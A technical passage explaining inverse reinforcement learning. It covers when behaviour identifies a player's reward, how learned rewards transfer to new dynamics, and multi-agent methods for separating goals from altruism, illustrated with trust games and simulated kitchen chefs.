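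The swap is the safer test, though, because the discount comparison relies on knowing the precision. A player with the button reward would also press "Give" 62% of the time if their precision fell from 1 to 0.56, but no change in precision can turn a preference for "Give" into one for "Keep".

Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two softmax players have the same reward but face sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors, their behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. The constant can't be recovered from behaviour because adding 5, for example, to every reward in an endless task changes no choice. Their condition for "sufficiently different" is hard to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns it into a calculation called the rank condition.

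The two players' behaviour determines the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank condition holds, meaning that the number of independent equations is one less than the number of unknowns. Each state has two unknowns, which are how good it is for each player. Each combination of state and action gives one equation, because the reward inferred from one player's behaviour must match the reward inferred from the other's. Some equations repeat information in the others, so they don't count as independent.

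Few social experiments will fully meet this condition. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can meet it if the state includes something that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather. In a kitchen, this could be which soup the customers order. A chef might get a bonus for every second a tomato order is on the screen, and nobody could tell, because the bonus would not change what the chef does.

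Full identification is often unnecessary. The button game fails the rank condition even with the swap, because adding 1 to the reward for each outcome and subtracting 0.9 from the reward for each button would change no choice under either arrangement. But the swap still shows whether the player follows the outcome or the button, which is what matters here. Rolland and colleagues give a separate, weaker condition under which behaviour in two environments is enough to work out the best behaviour in a third.

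All of these results assume that the reward stays the same when the rules change. This may not hold for people if each game triggers its own norm, as one of Cox's referees suggested. A new partner also changes the dynamics that a player faces, so experimenters can vary partners as well as rules to help identify the reward.

### Why a small change in the rules is not enough

The rank condition is either met or not, which can be misleading. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which two sets of dynamics meet the condition, but a completely wrong reward fits both almost perfectly.

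Their abstract example translates easily into a game with a partner. The player wants the partner to have a resource. In one condition, the buttons do nothing, and the partner has the resource a quarter of the time. In the other, the partner has it three quarters of the time, but pressing one of the buttons while the partner lacks it lowers the chance slightly, say by one percentage point.

The buttons have so little effect that even a caring player presses them almost at random. With a precision of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a player who wants the partner to have the resource avoids the harmful button 50.2% of the time, and a player who wants the opposite avoids it 49.8% of the time. Distinguishing 50.2% from 50% by two standard errors would take about 200,000 presses, all made while the partner lacked the resource. With any realistic amount of data, a researcher could mistake a caring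 player for a spiteful one.

The mistake becomes serious when the buttons gain more power. Under the new rules, the partner always has the resource in the next step unless the player presses a button to take it away. A player who reliably follows the correct reward never presses the button, but one who reliably follows the reversed reward presses it at every opportunity, so the partner has the resource only every other step.

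Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the two sets of dynamics are. Under each set, the changes to the reward that a researcher cannot detect from behaviour form a flat space, like a plane in three dimensions. With data from both sets, only changes that lie in both spaces remain undetectable. If the spaces are nearly parallel, a change can lie close to both without lying exactly in either, and a small error in the data can then cause a large error in the inferred reward. The principal angles between the spaces measure how far they are from parallel.

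They call a learned reward ε-transferable if a player who optimises it loses at most ε, judged by the true reward, under every set of dynamics in question. With data from two sets of dynamics, they guarantee

ε = (error in explaining the observed behaviour) / (constant × sin²(θ/2))

where θ is the second principal angle. (The smallest angle is always zero because of the undetectable constant.) Reducing θ from 60 degrees to 6 makes the guarantee about 90 times weaker. The constant doesn't depend on θ. With data from only one set of dynamics, they can still guarantee approximate transfer to others that are similar enough.

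The test used simulated players on a grid where wind sometimes pushed them off course. One player faced a north wind and the other an east wind of equal strength. Stronger winds made the two players' dynamics differ more, and the learned rewards then transferred better to a south wind and to a grid with rearranged controls.

The guarantee is much too pessimistic to use for predicting the actual error. For softmax players with a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of up to 1 and a precision of 1, one of the factors multiplying the error is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their results are worst-case conditions and may not be tight. The practical advice to use substantially different environments is still sound. A second kitchen that differs from the first by one floor tile adds little information, but reversing which action helps the partner adds a great deal.

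### Restricting the reward and covering the states

Researchers can also rule out rewards by assumption. If they assume that the reward depends only on outcomes, they can exclude the button reward, and a single arrangement of the buttons is enough. The formulas for altruism and inequity aversion satisfy this assumption because they contain only payoffs. Rolland and colleagues show more generally that a reward built from a short list of chosen features is easier to identify than one with a separate number for every state and action.

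Even when such restrictions are correct, behaviour does not always determine the reward. In a repeated trust game, the investor and trustee always alternate. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to the reward in every state where the investor moves and subtracting 1.11 in every state where the trustee moves would leave behaviour unchanged, because 0.9 × 1.11 is about 1. Both adjustments depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues give a condition that excludes these cases. All states must be linked in chains where, for each pair of neighbouring states, a player could at some point have reached either one.

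A wrong restriction has the same drawback as a formula that leaves out a motive. For example, if the model allows rewards only for outcomes, a chef's dislike of walking to the bridge may look like indifference to the other chef.

A restriction on the reward function can extend it to states that nobody visited, as the inequity-aversion formula does for new sums of money. Without such a restriction, the data have to cover those states. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour cannot identify rewards in states that the player cannot reach. States that the player could reach but rarely does cause a similar problem in practice. The data should therefore cover the states that players will reach in the new task. For example, if chefs will go to the far corner of the new kitchen, the old data need to include chefs who went there and had a real choice about what to do.

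### Methods for incomplete information

Several recent methods try to improve transfer when the data do not fully determine the reward.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider a researcher who has only demonstrations from one environment. Many rewards fit the demonstrations, and they imply different behaviour in the new environment. Picking one arbitrarily is optimistic, and preparing for the worst one can be too cautious, so Lazzati and Metelli average a bounded set of the rewards that fit and optimise that average, which they call the centroid. They derive a formula for the centroid, so the computer does not have to search the whole set. They also choose the set so that it favours no pattern of behaviour before the data arrive, unlike the usual practice of treating all rewards between −1 and 1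 as equally likely.

Averaging is a reasonable way to limit the damage from a bad guess, but it doesn't reveal the player's preference. In the button game, a crude average over the mixtures of outcome and button rewards gives the two rewards equal weight. Under that average, the player would be indifferent between the buttons after the swap, as in the last row of the table above, so we still wouldn't know whether the player cares about the partner.

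Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address a different problem, which is how errors in the estimated reward affect behaviour in the new environment. If the reward is estimated in the old environment and then optimised in the new one as though it were correct, the errors carry over in proportion. Their coupled minimax method solves the equations for both environments together. This cancels the proportional effect of one kind of error, the mismatch left in the old environment's equations, so the remaining effect shrinks faster than the error itself. Errors in estimating the dynamics remain. Results from a simulator of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, were consistent with the theory.

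The method needs old data that cover the states the new behaviour will visit. It also needs a normalisation, which is a convention for selecting one reward from all those that fit. The researcher specifies the average reward in every state under some reference way of choosing. This choice can decide the question being studied. In the button game, setting the average to zero in every state removes any reward for the outcome and puts the whole difference of 0.9 on the buttons. To select the outcome reward, the researcher must specify beforehand that the partner's having the resource is worth 1. The coupled method therefore reduces statistical error, but the researcher resolves the ambiguity by assumption.

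Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of normalisation but do more to handle unvisited states. They combine data from many people who act in the same environment but have different rewards, and assume that everyone's choice tendencies are mixtures of a few shared patterns. If one chef never visits the far corner, the method estimates what that chef would do there from chefs who did visit it and who behaved similarly elsewhere. This means no single person has to visit every state, as long as the group covers them all.

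In the experiments, the method recovered rewards in states a person had not visited and transferred better than the alternatives. It also ran up to 13 times faster than a method that fitted each of 128 rewards separately. The guarantees apply to the exact calculation, but the experiments used a faster approximation. The main risk is that the method assumes shared patterns. If a chef avoids the bridge because of a dislike that nobody else has, the other chefs' behaviour would be a poor guide.

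### Choosing which rules to observe

When data is hard to collect, the experimenter can choose each new set of dynamics to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that first cycles through the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the dynamics under which the player's behaviour would provide the most new information. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the player's precision is known.

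They prove that the loss across the available dynamics falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many sets of dynamics there are to choose from. Dynamics outside that collection may have a second source of error, from parts of the reward that none of the available dynamics can reveal. Reducing this error requires adding different dynamics to the collection rather than more demonstrations.

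In one experiment, Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations from simulated players in tasks with 20 states and five actions, then tested it on 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, for two kinds of training collection. In one, all ten sets of dynamics differed from each other to a similar degree; in the other, some were near-duplicates and others were unusual.

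| Method | Evenly varied training dynamics | Unevenly varied training dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after an initial cycle | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through all the dynamics | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned under one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning under one set of dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Most of the improvement on the evenly varied collection came simply from using several sets of dynamics. Active choice helped much more when the collection contained near-duplicates, because cycling wasted demonstrations on them. With only one set of dynamics, the learned reward did worse than behavioural cloning in both columns. Learning a reward therefore does not protect against changed dynamics if the data come from a single environment.

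The most informative environment is sometimes one where the player cannot succeed. In a second experiment, simulated players searched mazes for goals, and the active method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The players then wandered at random, which showed that they had no preference among the other squares. Similarly, a kitchen where chefs cannot deliver soup could show whether they value helping with the onions for its own sake. Villin and colleagues did not test the method on people, who might behave differently in a task they know to be impossible.

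### When the other player adapts

A researcher may want to know a player's reward to decide how to act towards that player. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study games in which a leader, who knows its own reward but not the follower's, commits to a strategy and the follower responds. They define the leader's loss as the difference between the best result the leader could have achieved and the result it gets by planning with the follower's learned reward. They call the follower's reward strategically identifiable if the leader can use the data to make this loss small, even when other details of the follower's reward remain unknown.

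Their main application is wildlife protection, with a ranger as leader and a poacher as follower. Suppose the ranger patrols the north of a park on half of all days, chosen at random, and the poacher decides each day whether to go there or stay at home. Staying at home is worth 0. One poacher fears capture, and values a trip north at 2 if the ranger is away and 0 if the ranger is there. Another doesn't mind capture and values the trip at 1 either way. The trip is worth 1 on average to either poacher, so with a precision of 1 both go north on 73% of days, and even years of records from this patrol schedule would not distinguish them.

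If the ranger moves to the north full-time, the poacher who fears capture will go there on 50% of days, and the other will still go on 73%. The ranger needs to know which poacher it faces to decide whether the extra patrols are worthwhile. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no method can guarantee a small loss from watching the responses to a single fixed policy, even with infinite data.

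The leader can solve this problem by varying its policy. Bergerault and colleagues give a method that chooses each policy for what it will reveal about the follower's reward. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the follower uses the softmax rule. Apart from slowly growing factors, the leader's loss falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of interactions, so four times as many interactions roughly halve it. The researchers also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest games. In their simulations, choosing policies this way improved both the estimated reward and the leader's results.

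The same problem affects experiments in which participants play against a computer program. If the program always mixes generous and selfish moves in the same proportions, and participants choose before seeing its move, their choices show only how much they value each option on average. A participant who wants to reward generosity can then make the same choices as one who doesn't care how the program behaves. Changing the proportions between blocks of rounds, and telling participants about the change, would distinguish the two.

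## Inferring the rewards of several agents acting over many steps

Only the poacher's reward was unknown in the wildlife park, but a researcher watching two chefs share a kitchen knows neither chef's reward. Before inferring those rewards, the researcher has to assume something about how the chefs' choices are related, because each chef's best action depends on what the other will do.

The classic assumption is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own behaviour. It leaves no room for mistakes, so researchers often assume a quantal response equilibrium instead, with the softmax rule for every player:

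P_i(a | s) = exp(κ·Q_i(s, a)) / (the sum of exp(κ·Q_i) over all of player i's actions)

Here Q_i(s, a) is the total reward player i expects after taking action a in state s, averaged over what the others are likely to do. The others' action probabilities depend on player i's in the same way, so the formula must hold for all players at once. As the precision κ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

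Computing an equilibrium from scratch can be very slow. A researcher who has already observed the players can avoid this by fixing the behaviour of all but one of them to what was observed. The fixed players then become part of the environment's dynamics, which leaves an ordinary single-player problem.

### Solving for one player at a time

Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, based a method on this idea. They clone every player's behaviour, then run single-player inverse reinforcement learning for each player in turn while the clones act as the other players. They prove that the observed behaviour is close to an equilibrium under the inferred rewards.

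The rewards can still be misleading, as their example of the game of chicken shows. Two drivers approach a crossing. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1, but if both go straight, each loses 10. In the demonstrations, the first driver always swerved and the second always went straight. The method gave the first driver a reward of 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, whatever the other driver did. These rewards explain the demonstrations perfectly, but they fail if the first driver meets someone who always swerves. The best response is then to go straight, while under the learned reward the driver would still swerve.

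Fu and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulated auction with four bidders, where the winner pays what they bid. They learned one bidder's reward, then made the item worth less to the other three and let all four adjust. The table shows the bidder's average payoff.

| How the bidder chooses bids | Original rivals | New rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the true reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copies the original bidding | 0.208 | 0.386 |
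| Uses a learned neural reward | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Uses a learned value for the item | 0.252 | 0.458 |

Against new rivals, the neural reward did no better than a copy of the old bids, as the difference between them was well within the variation between runs. The last method did almost as well as the true reward because the researchers had built the auction's rules into it, leaving only the item's value to learn. This requires knowing the form of the reward in advance. Fu and colleagues suggest observing the same player with different partners instead, but they did not try it.

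Adversarial methods train two neural networks against each other. One generates behaviour for all the players, while the other learns to tell that behaviour apart from the demonstrations and supplies the reward. Yu, Song and Ermon published a version called MAAIRL in 2019, and newer studies still use it as a baseline. According to Fu and colleagues, MAAIRL requires the game to have only one equilibrium.

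Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, avoid this contest between networks. Their method, MAMQL, learns Q_i from the demonstrations and then works back to the immediate reward:

average reward(s, a) = Q_i(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the next state)

They tested it in a kitchen, a driving simulator and a new game called Gems. They report that it often beat earlier methods by a factor of two to five on reward earned, data required and accuracy of the learned rewards.

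The formula averages a player's reward over what the other players do. In Gems, a player earns 1 for a gem of their own colour and 6 for a purple gem, but the purple gem only pays out if both players are standing on purple gems at the same time. If the partner steps onto a purple gem 10% of the time, the player earns 0.6 on average for doing the same, less than for a gem of their own colour. If the partner does it half the time, the average is 3. The average reward therefore depends on the partner as well as the player. MAMQL also fits a reward for each combination of actions, but many different sets of rewards have the same averages.

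### What one equilibrium leaves open

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) describes all the reward functions that fit the observed behavior instead of picking one. Its running example is a stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose stag or hare. Each gets 3 if both choose stag, 1 if both choose hare and 0 if they choose differently.

Suppose we see both hunters choose stag every time. If this is a Nash equilibrium, neither would gain by switching to hare alone, but we learn nothing about what they would get if both switched. One reward that fits gives each hunter 2 when both choose stag, 0 when they differ and −1 when both choose hare. Under this reward, stag is the better choice for each hunter whatever the other does. In the real game, two hunters who each expect the other to choose hare will both choose hare, but the learned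 reward predicts that they will still choose stag.

Occasional mistakes provide more information. In Freihaut and Ramponi's second example, the hunters choose stag 78% and 89% of the time, which is what the softmax rule predicts for precisions of 0.5 and 1. Let x be the advantage of stag when the other hunter chooses stag, and y the advantage of hare when the other chooses hare. Each hunter's behaviour gives one equation:

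- First hunter: 0.89x − 0.11y = ln(0.78/0.22) / 0.5 = 2.53
- Second hunter: 0.78x − 0.22y = ln(0.89/0.11) / 1 = 2.09

The solution is x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1, as in the real game. But this works only because we assumed both hunters have the same payoffs, and because their precisions are known and different. Otherwise there are more unknowns than equations.

The problem is general because a reward that depends on everybody's actions has a separate number for each combination of actions, and a player's behaviour reveals only averages over these numbers. Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that identifying the rewards requires further assumptions. For example, they show that behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if one player's gain is always the other's loss and each player's action contributes separately to the reward.

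### Separating goals from altruism

Villin and Dimitrakakis make a different assumption, which suits games of trust and altruism better. Each player has an intrinsic reward r_i, which depends on the state and that player's own action, and an altruism weight λ_i. In a group of n players, player i acts on the effective reward

R_i = r_i + λ_i/(n − 1) × (the sum of the other players' intrinsic rewards)

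Dividing by n − 1 turns the sum into an average, so λ means the same thing in groups of any size. If every player has λ = −1, the effective rewards add up to zero and the game is purely competitive. If every player has λ = n − 1, they all have the same effective reward.

With two players, this is the linear altruism formula with intrinsic rewards in place of payoffs. The change makes inference much harder. In a trust game, the experimenter sets the payoffs and only has to estimate λ. In a kitchen, one chef may care about cooking and another about delivering, so the researcher has to infer both what each chef wants and how much each cares about what the other wants.

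Watching one pair of chefs cannot separate altruism from an intrinsic reward for the helpful action. Suppose a chef can keep an onion, which is worth 0, or leave it for a partner who turns 80% of such onions into soup, with each soup worth 1 to the partner. If the chef has λ = 0.5 and no intrinsic reward for leaving onions, leaving one is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. It is worth the same to a selfish chef (λ = 0) who enjoys putting onions on the counter, with an intrinsic reward of r = 0.4. At a precision of 5, both chefs leave the onion 88% of the time. Any r and λ with r + 0.8λ = 0.4 would fit equally well.

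If the same chef is instead paired with someone who uses only 20% of the onions, the altruist's value for leaving one falls to 0.1, and the probability of leaving it falls to 62%. The onion enthusiast still leaves it 88% of the time. If we observe 62%, then r + 0.2λ = 0.1, and the two equations have only one solution, λ = 0.5 and r = 0. Changing the partner distinguishes the two explanations, as swapping the buttons did in the last section.

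Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this result. If the researcher observes every player in two groups, and the other members behave differently enough to meet the rank condition, the data determine every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. This design requires only one extra player and three groups, so three chefs working in pairs would be enough.

The proof supposes that a wrong λ for one chef also fits the data. The error adds some multiple of the partner's expected reward to that chef's effective reward, so something else has to cancel it:

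- The values of future states can't do it. The rank condition allows them to shift only by a constant, and the error varies from state to state.
- The chef's own intrinsic reward can't do it either, because it would have to cancel a different error with each partner.
- The partners' intrinsic rewards could cancel a doubled λ if they were all halved. But the partners would then pursue their own goals half as strongly, which would show in their behaviour.

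This convincingly explains why several groups help, but the proof has two gaps. It rules out each way of cancelling the error individually, then concludes without argument that no combination of them would work. It also requires the other players' rewards to vary from state to state. If a chef's partners were indifferent to everything that happened in the kitchen, the chef could not help or harm them, so any λ would predict the same behaviour.

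### Two ways to fit the model

The theorem assumes perfect data, a known precision and a rank condition that is hard to check. For real data, Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two Bayesian methods. Both repeatedly move a guess at everyone's r and λ towards higher probability and add random noise. Over many steps, the guesses form a sample from the posterior.

The first method, the direct reward posterior, repeats three steps:

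1. Take the current r and λ for every player, and draw a precision from its prior.
2. Compute the quantal response equilibrium for each group.
3. Calculate how probable the demonstrations are under those equilibria, and adjust the guess.

The second step is slow. On one set of games, the direct method took about 6,200 seconds, against 384 for the faster version of their alternative, the policy-oriented reward posterior. That method never computes an equilibrium:

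1. For each group, sample policies that could have produced the demonstrations, ignoring rewards for the moment. (A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.)
2. Take the current r and λ for every player, and draw a precision.
3. Work out each player's softmax response to the other players' sampled policies.
4. Measure the gap between this response and the player's own sampled policy, and adjust the guess to reduce it.

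The gap in a single state is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose a chef leaves the onion 80% of the time. If the softmax response under one candidate reward is to leave it 75% of the time, the gap is 0.007. If the response under another is to leave it 30% of the time, the gap is 0.53. The method multiplies each candidate's prior probability by exp(−c × gap), where c sets how strictly it penalises departures from the softmax rule. If c is 10, the first candidate keeps 93% of its weight and the second keeps 0.5%. In a full game, the method adds up each player's gaps over all states and uses the largest total.

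Villin and Dimitrakakis call this the policy stability gap. They also tried measuring how much a player could gain by switching to the best possible policy, but that measure did much worse in their tests.

The priors strongly influence the estimates. Villin and Dimitrakakis restrict intrinsic rewards to between 0 and 1 and altruism to between −5 and 5, and their prior pulls rewards towards a common middle value. When they made the reward prior nearly flat, the estimated intrinsic rewards were no better than random guesses.

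### Results with simulated players

The main test used randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Each group of three came from the same four simulated players, so there were four possible groups. Every method got 200 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or divided equally among the four. The table shows the squared error in the estimated altruism weights, on a scale where random guessing would score 1.

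| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented, stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policy-oriented, best-policy gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | not tested | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | not tested | 3.313 |

If the random guesses cover the whole range from −5 to 5, an error of 0.024 means a typical estimate is off by about half a unit, and 0.352 means about two units. Using several groups clearly helps the policy-oriented method. Comparing its error of 0.024 with MAMQL's 0.855 overstates its advantage, because MAMQL had data from only one group. With equal data, the errors are 0.352 and 0.855. However, MAMQL had the advantage of being given the true precision.

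The direct method's result of 0.059 is harder to reconcile with the argument, because it came from a single group, which in theory isn't enough to separate altruism from goals. The prior and the limits on the rewards probably supplied the missing information, since the simulated players followed exactly the model that the direct method assumes. So missing information can explain only part of the policy-oriented method's error with one group, and the rest must come from the method itself. In games with four players, the direct method was less reliable, and all the methods performed poorly without several groups.

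The second test was the kitchen experiment from the first section. Chef 1 wanted to deliver soup, chef 3 wanted to cook it, and chef 2 wanted to do both. Their altruism weights were between −0.25 and 0, so all were selfish or slightly spiteful. Each method had 1,000 demonstrations, either from only the pair of chefs 1 and 2 or from all three pairs.

Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced chef 1 or chef 2 with an AI partner. The partner pursued the absent chef's inferred goals, plus the remaining chef's inferred goals multiplied by an altruism weight, for which the researchers tried values from −8 to 8. The remaining chef selfishly pursued their own true goals. The figures in the first section compare each partner with an ideal one, and the table adds the results with only one pair.

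| Method | Error in the AI partner's actions | Error in the chef's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented, three pairs | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| Policy-oriented, one pair | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.188 | 0.548 |

With three pairs, the method produced partners close to the ideal across the whole range, though none of the chefs it learned from was kind. This is good evidence that it learned the chefs' goals. With one pair, it did much worse, and its actions were further from the ideal than the clone's.

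The clone's 0.548 is a less useful comparison. The clone has no altruism setting, so it behaves the same whether the researchers want a partner with λ = −8 or λ = 8, and it was bound to do badly on average over that range.

The kitchen results also give little evidence of how well the method measures altruism in people who differ slightly. The altruism error there was 0.008. On the same reading of the scale, a typical estimate was off by about 0.3, while the chefs' true weights differed by at most 0.25. The AI partners still did well because the researchers set the partners' altruism by hand and needed only the inferred goals.

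### How a kind partner can do harm

A higher altruism setting could make MAMQL's partner hurt the other chef, as it sometimes did in the kitchen. In a small example, chef 2 gets 0.1 from cooking a soup, and chef 1 gets 1 from delivering it. Chef 2 has λ = −0.25, so when working with chef 1, cooking is worth 0.1 − 0.25 × 1 = −0.15 to chef 2, who therefore tends to avoid it.

Suppose a researcher sees only this pair and attributes everything chef 2 does to intrinsic reward. The researcher concludes that chef 2 dislikes cooking, with a reward of −0.15. An AI partner then replaces chef 1 and has to decide whether to let chef 2 reach the pot. For the AI, a soup is worth 1 for the delivery plus λ times its estimate of chef 2's reward from cooking.

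| Altruism setting | Value of a soup, using the wrong reward | Value of a soup, using the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 8 | −0.2 | 1.8 |

With its altruism set to 8, the AI blocks the pot to spare chef 2 a task that chef 2 actually enjoys. A selfish partner would have done less harm, because the altruism setting multiplies the error in the inferred reward. Watching chef 2 work with someone who doesn't care about deliveries would have revealed the mistake, because chef 2 would have cooked more.

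### The equilibrium is not always unique

Villin and Dimitrakakis state that a given set of rewards has only one quantal response equilibrium, and Freihaut and Ramponi also rely on this claim. Both papers cite a 2021 paper by Leonardos and colleagues on multi-agent competition. The claim does not hold for games where players benefit from coordinating.

Suppose two chefs meet in a corridor and each keeps left or right. Both earn 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. If one chef keeps left with probability q, then left is worth q to the other and right is worth 1 − q. In equilibrium, both chefs keep left with the same probability p, and the softmax rule requires

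p = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(2p − 1)))

A probability of 0.5 always satisfies this. At a precision of 3, so do 0.93 and 0.07, which means the chefs may usually keep left, usually keep right or choose at random. Near p = 0.5, if one chef becomes one percentage point more likely to keep left, the other becomes κ/2 points more likely to do the same. The extra equilibria appear when the precision κ exceeds 2, because each response is then larger than the last until the chefs settle on a side. At lower precisions, the responses shrink and the chefs return to choosing at random.

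The stag hunt has the same problem. At the precisions in Freihaut and Ramponi's example, the game has one equilibrium. If both hunters have a precision of 5, it has three, including one where both nearly always choose stag and one where both choose hare more than 99% of the time.

Villin and Dimitrakakis's model includes games like these. Each player's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and that player's own action, but two chefs who pass each other safely can reach a state that rewards them both. With a discount factor of 0.9, extra equilibria appear above a precision of 2.2 if the chefs are selfish, and above 1.1 if both have λ = 1. Altruism makes the problem more common because each chef also values the other's success.

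The theorem about groups does not require a unique equilibrium, because it starts from observed behaviour and the softmax formula holds at every equilibrium. The policy-oriented method does not require one either, for the same reason. The true reward leaves a gap of zero whichever side the chefs have settled on.

The direct method is more likely to infer the wrong reward because it computes only one equilibrium for each candidate reward, and the chefs may be playing a different one. Suppose they keep left 93% of the time, but for the true reward the method finds the equilibrium where they keep right. The true reward then gives each observed choice of left a probability of only 7%. A false reward that gives each chef 0.86 for keeping left, regardless of what the other does, predicts the observed 93%, so the method would strongly favor it. The false reward would then predict wrongly when a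 chef meets a new partner who always keeps right. A chef who wants to match would keep right with that partner 95% of the time, but the false reward predicts that the chef will still usually keep left.

Knowing the correct reward is not enough to predict which equilibrium new players will settle on, so a wrong prediction about their behaviour does not always mean the inferred reward is wrong.

It is hard to tell how much this affected the experiments, because Villin and Dimitrakakis are inconsistent about what their parameter β means. They set it to 0.1 in the random games and 0.05 in the kitchen. In their formulas β is the precision, so at 0.05 a chef would choose an action worth a whole extra delivery only 5% more often than the alternative, which is close to random. But they also describe a prior that favours small values of β as an expectation of confident behaviour, which makes sense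 only if β is the inverse of the precision. The precisions would then be 10 and 20, far above the threshold in the corridor example.

### What would be different with people

All the players in these experiments were simulated, and their rewards had exactly the form the policy-oriented method assumes. The results show that the method can recover goals and altruism when its model is right. Charness and Rabin found that people's concern for others often depends on who is ahead, and the model has no term for that.

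The method also requires the dynamics to be known, which is realistic for a video game whose rules the researcher wrote. The size of the environment is a bigger obstacle. The kitchen has only one pot, and the chefs don't face in any direction, but Villin and Dimitrakakis report that it was the largest version that fit in their graphics card's memory.

The simulated chefs supplied far more data than people could. A thousand demonstrations of 1,000 steps each contain a million joint moves, an average of almost 300 per state. With less data, many states would have no observations. In the kitchen experiment, the prior on policies makes the sampled probabilities in such states almost equal, and the stability gap gives these states the same weight as any other. The method would therefore tend to treat missing data as evidence of the chef's indifference.

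Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that players know one another's intrinsic rewards. They suggest that this is reasonable for people who are familiar with each other, but strangers in a laboratory have to guess. A chef who wrongly thinks a partner wants tomatoes may work hard to supply them, yet under the model, the chef would appear to ignore the partner's need for onions. The same confusion between beliefs and preferences made pessimistic investors look risk-averse in the repeated trust game.

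The model also gives all players the same precision. If one chef is half as precise as the others, the method will estimate that chef's intrinsic rewards and concern for others at half their true size. To explain what a partner does for that chef, it will then estimate the partner's altruism weight at twice its true value. With several groups, these distortions may conflict, and the estimates will then be a compromise that fits no player well.

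Finally, comparing groups depends on the assumption that each player's λ is the same with every partner. This is probably the least realistic assumption for people, who tend to be kinder to some partners than to others. Suppose the chef who leaves onions still has no interest in onions, but has a λ of 0.5 with the first partner and 1 with the second. Leaving an onion is then worth 0.4 to the chef with the first partner and 0.2 with the second. A researcher who assumes a single λ solves r + 0.8λ = 0.4 and r + 0.2λ = 0.2, and gets λ = 0.33 and r = 0.13. The chef appears to enjoy leaving onions and to care less about either partner than the chef really does.

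Using a separate λ for each partner does not solve the problem, because every new partner adds an unknown along with an equation. The researcher would instead have to keep the same pair and change the kitchen, for example by moving the pot so that the first partner can use only 20% of the onions. If the chef's λ towards that partner stays the same, the two layouts are enough to separate λ from the chef's own goals.

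## Testing a learned reward in situations it was not fitted to

Data from several partners and layouts narrow down the rewards a player could have, but the reward a researcher infers may still be wrong. The direct test is to predict what people will do in a new situation, then have them play it.

### The procedure

The test has five steps:

1. Choose a new situation in which rival explanations predict different behaviour.
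2. Freeze the learned reward, the precision and any assumptions about players' beliefs, and record the predictions before anyone plays.
3. Plan afresh, by working out what a player with this reward would do under the new payoffs, partner or dynamics.
4. Have the people whose choices supplied the reward play the new situation for real money.
5. Compare their choices with the predictions, and with the predictions of simpler models.

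The first step matters because different rewards predict the same behavior in many new situations. For example, under all four rules in the first section, the trustee returns the same amount until the amount sent or the multiplier changes. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes two rewards for a small grid that lead to the same best route when every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, one of the rewards makes it worth taking a detour to stay clear of a penalty. Anyone who tested only the grid without slips would think the two rewards were equivalent.

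*GENSTRAT* (2026) is a good example of fixing predictions before any match, though it measures how well AI models play card games, not what they value. The researchers used each model's results in 50 games to predict its strength in ten new ones. The predicted and observed rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.96. In ten other games with no betting, which were less like the originals, the models' strength still had a rank correlation of 0.83 with their strength in the first 50.

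Planning afresh in a dictator game only requires putting the new payoffs into the formula and applying the softmax rule, but in a kitchen a program has to learn a whole policy from scratch. Reusing the policy it developed while fitting the reward can mislead, because that policy can be good even when the reward is bad. Gleave and colleagues tested this in a maze with AIRL, an adversarial method for single agents. They scored policies by the true reward, where scores closer to zero are better. The policies that two versions of AIRL developed during fitting scored −5.05 and −5.43, about the same as an agent trained on the true reward (−5.19). New agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards in the same maze scored −30.7 and −27.3. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports similar failures with rewards learned from people's preferences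 and calls for more tests that retrain a policy from scratch.

### Five distances from the data

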